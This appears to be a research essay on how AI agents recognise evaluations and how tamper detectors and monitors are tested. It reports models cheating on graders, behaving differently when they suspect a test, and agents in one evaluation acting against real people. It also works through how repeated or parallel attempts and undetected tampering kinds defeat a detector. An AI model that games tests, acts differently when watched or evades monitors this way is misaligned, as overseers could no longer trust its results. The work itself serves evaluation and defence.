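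*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured made a large one. A false description of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

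A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs on a task with a planted temptation to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

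The two results may be compatible. The line in the second experiment revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which also gave the model a good idea of the test's purpose. If that explains the drop, evaluators should worry more about whether an agent can guess what a test is for than whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen's results support this explanation, but nobody has tested it on Fable 5.2.

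A low cheating rate on planted opportunities to cheat may also be misleading. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on the benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited an accidental flaw in the grader of an ordinary task, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 in general. Fable 5.2 may have learned to avoid obvious traps.

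### Looking inside the model and making tests realistic

An evaluator can look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic also examines whether the recognition affects what the model does. An investigator studies readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript. In 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the readouts connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

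Researchers can estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test by suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also tried this on a Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, according to a passage from its documentation that appears in an online discussion started by Ivanov. Suppressing one pattern linked to tests made that model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, which suggests that the loss of recognition caused the change. Being able to suppress recognition is an advantage over biometrics, but it requires access that outside evaluators rarely have.

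The evaluator can also make the test more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from real conversations and having a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It classified traditional benchmarks as tests nearly 100% of the time.

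Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and replaying their commands on live systems could do damage. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a classifier comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original code, a database of past replies and read-only access to some systems, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

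The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also needs private records of real use, and a large change in what the model can do may change what people ask of it. But for tampering that happens once in a few hundred runs, it could give evaluators a check that is realistic and hidden, unlike an obvious trap.

Another idea is to keep models from learning about the checks. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of particular evaluations and monitoring systems from training data. This resembles NIST's practice of not disclosing attack types. The proposal so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, and filtering can't stop a capable agent from inferring details of the checks from its task.

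Secrecy therefore carries over well as protection against detector developers but only weakly against the agent. A hidden check is still useful if it looks like ordinary work, but evaluators shouldn't assume that an agent that passes it would behave the same way elsewhere.

### Fifty attempts at a 2% miss rate

If a detector misses 2% of tampering attempts, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), as would an attacker facing a liveness test with the same miss rate. Limiting the number of attempts lowers this chance, and stopping the agent when the detector raises an alarm lowers it more.

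| Rule | Chance of at least one undetected success |
|---|---|
| One agent makes 50 attempts and nobody responds to alarms | 64% |
| One agent may make only 5 attempts | 9.6% |
| The evaluator stops the agent at its third alarm | 5.9% |
| The evaluator stops the agent at its first alarm | 2% |
| 50 copies make one attempt each, and an alarm stops only the copy that caused it | 64% |
| 10 copies make one attempt each before an alarm can stop them all | 18% |

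If the evaluator stops the agent at the first alarm, the agent succeeds only if the detector misses its first attempt. Running fifty copies of the agent removes this protection unless an alarm for one copy stops the others. The evaluator also needs to respond quickly, because the other copies can still make their attempts until it does.

After an alarm, the evaluator also needs to find out what caused it before she runs the task again. If she just discards each run that raises an alarm and repeats the task until a run raises none, she gives the agent back its 50 attempts. Most alarms may be false when tampering is rare, so at the first one she should pause and investigate without presuming that the agent tampered.

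Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If the 2% comes from one kind of tampering that the detector never catches, an agent that uses only this kind will succeed every time without raising an alarm, and so will any copies of the agent that learn the method.

Some organisations already stop work after an alarm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone outside their task and taken action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, added monitoring during runs, and reassessed how it designs evaluations. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The 2% figure in the table depends on monitoring during runs, because an alarm that arrives after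 the run has ended can't stop the second attempt.

### A test for tamper detectors

Biometric testing suggests a way to measure whether a tamper detector is good enough. The following design is an inference from the standards and NIST's public test.

1. The laboratory names the species of tampering, such as rewriting tests, special-casing known inputs, forging a results file and deleting log entries.
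2. It collects at least 300 attempts of each species, on tasks where it can check the true outcome separately. It also collects honest runs, including clumsy and unusual ones.
3. The detector's developer fixes the threshold in advance. The laboratory then reports the miss rate for the worst species and the share of honest runs that cause a false alarm.
4. It records how much time, skill and access each successful attempt required.
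5. It keeps some species secret and limits how often a developer can submit a detector.
6. It lets the attackers see which attempts failed and try again. After each round, it retests the detector on old and new attempts.

Existing AI evaluations already sort cheating into named species. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes 331 tasks that agents can pass by cheating. It includes 2,243 records in which the agent's program passes the tests without real logic and 1,071 in which the agent makes up the expected output, though a record can belong to more than one category. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) has 54 subcategories. Quan and colleagues combined eleven collections under six broad headings, which at least lets researchers compare detectors across them.

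Researchers can supply the missing ground truth by planting cheating or temptations to cheat. *Aligning Autoresearch* combines 41 records of natural cheating with 128 in which researchers inserted the hacking commands themselves, because agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants temptations such as a hidden solution and records whether the agent opens them. Every case it flags is genuine, but it counts an agent that cheats in some other way as honest. If a detector caught that agent, the test would score the correct alarm as false, so the laboratory would have to review some of the supposed false alarms by hand.

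Existing benchmarks also report results by species, but not in the form a buyer needs. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors from *RH-Detect* on five kinds of cheating, measured across honest and dishonest transcripts combined.

| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the reward code | 99.1% | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Padding or style tricks | 95.3% | 94.7% | 66.2% |
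| Passing tests without a real solution | 90.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Interfering with the test environment | 72.1% | 67.4% | 79.1% |
| Deception | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| **Honest transcripts flagged** | 3.5% | 2.2% | 35.3% |

The two best detectors are more than 93% accurate overall but much weaker on interference with the test environment, the category closest to attacks on the sensor and the channel. The estimate for that category is rough because it had at most 43 transcripts. Even a detector that caught 43 out of 43 attempts could have a true miss rate as high as 6.7%. If one run in 1,000 involved tampering, even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 2.2%, would mean at least 20 false alarms for every correct detection.

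Measuring attacker effort is less developed. Evaluators do measure it for safeguards against misuse. According to the UK government, the time expert testers needed to find a general way past a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. For monitors of agents, Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of standard attacks but up to 23% of better-prepared ones, so a certificate based only on the standard attacks would have been badly misleading.

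AI oversight mostly lacks tests that use undisclosed species, meaning types of attack that developers haven't been shown. Quan and colleagues tested their trained detectors on collections left out of training, but all the collections are public, so other developers can train on them. Someone would have to maintain a private set of attacks, as NIST did, and replace species as developers learned to detect them.

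Developers have begun to run repeated rounds of testing on their own systems. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. Improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These rounds need agents that adapt to the detector, and the early datasets had none. Roger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers train an agent and measure whether it succeeds, instead of relying on fixed examples.

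A developer that makes both the model and the test has a conflict of interest, and outsiders are only now getting the access they would need. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI, with the right to publish the conditions and limits of their work. Neither pilot is a certification test or sets a maximum miss rate, but both let outsiders see training, internal evaluations or internal use. A biometric laboratory can test a finished product without such access, but an evaluator of AI agents probably needs it.
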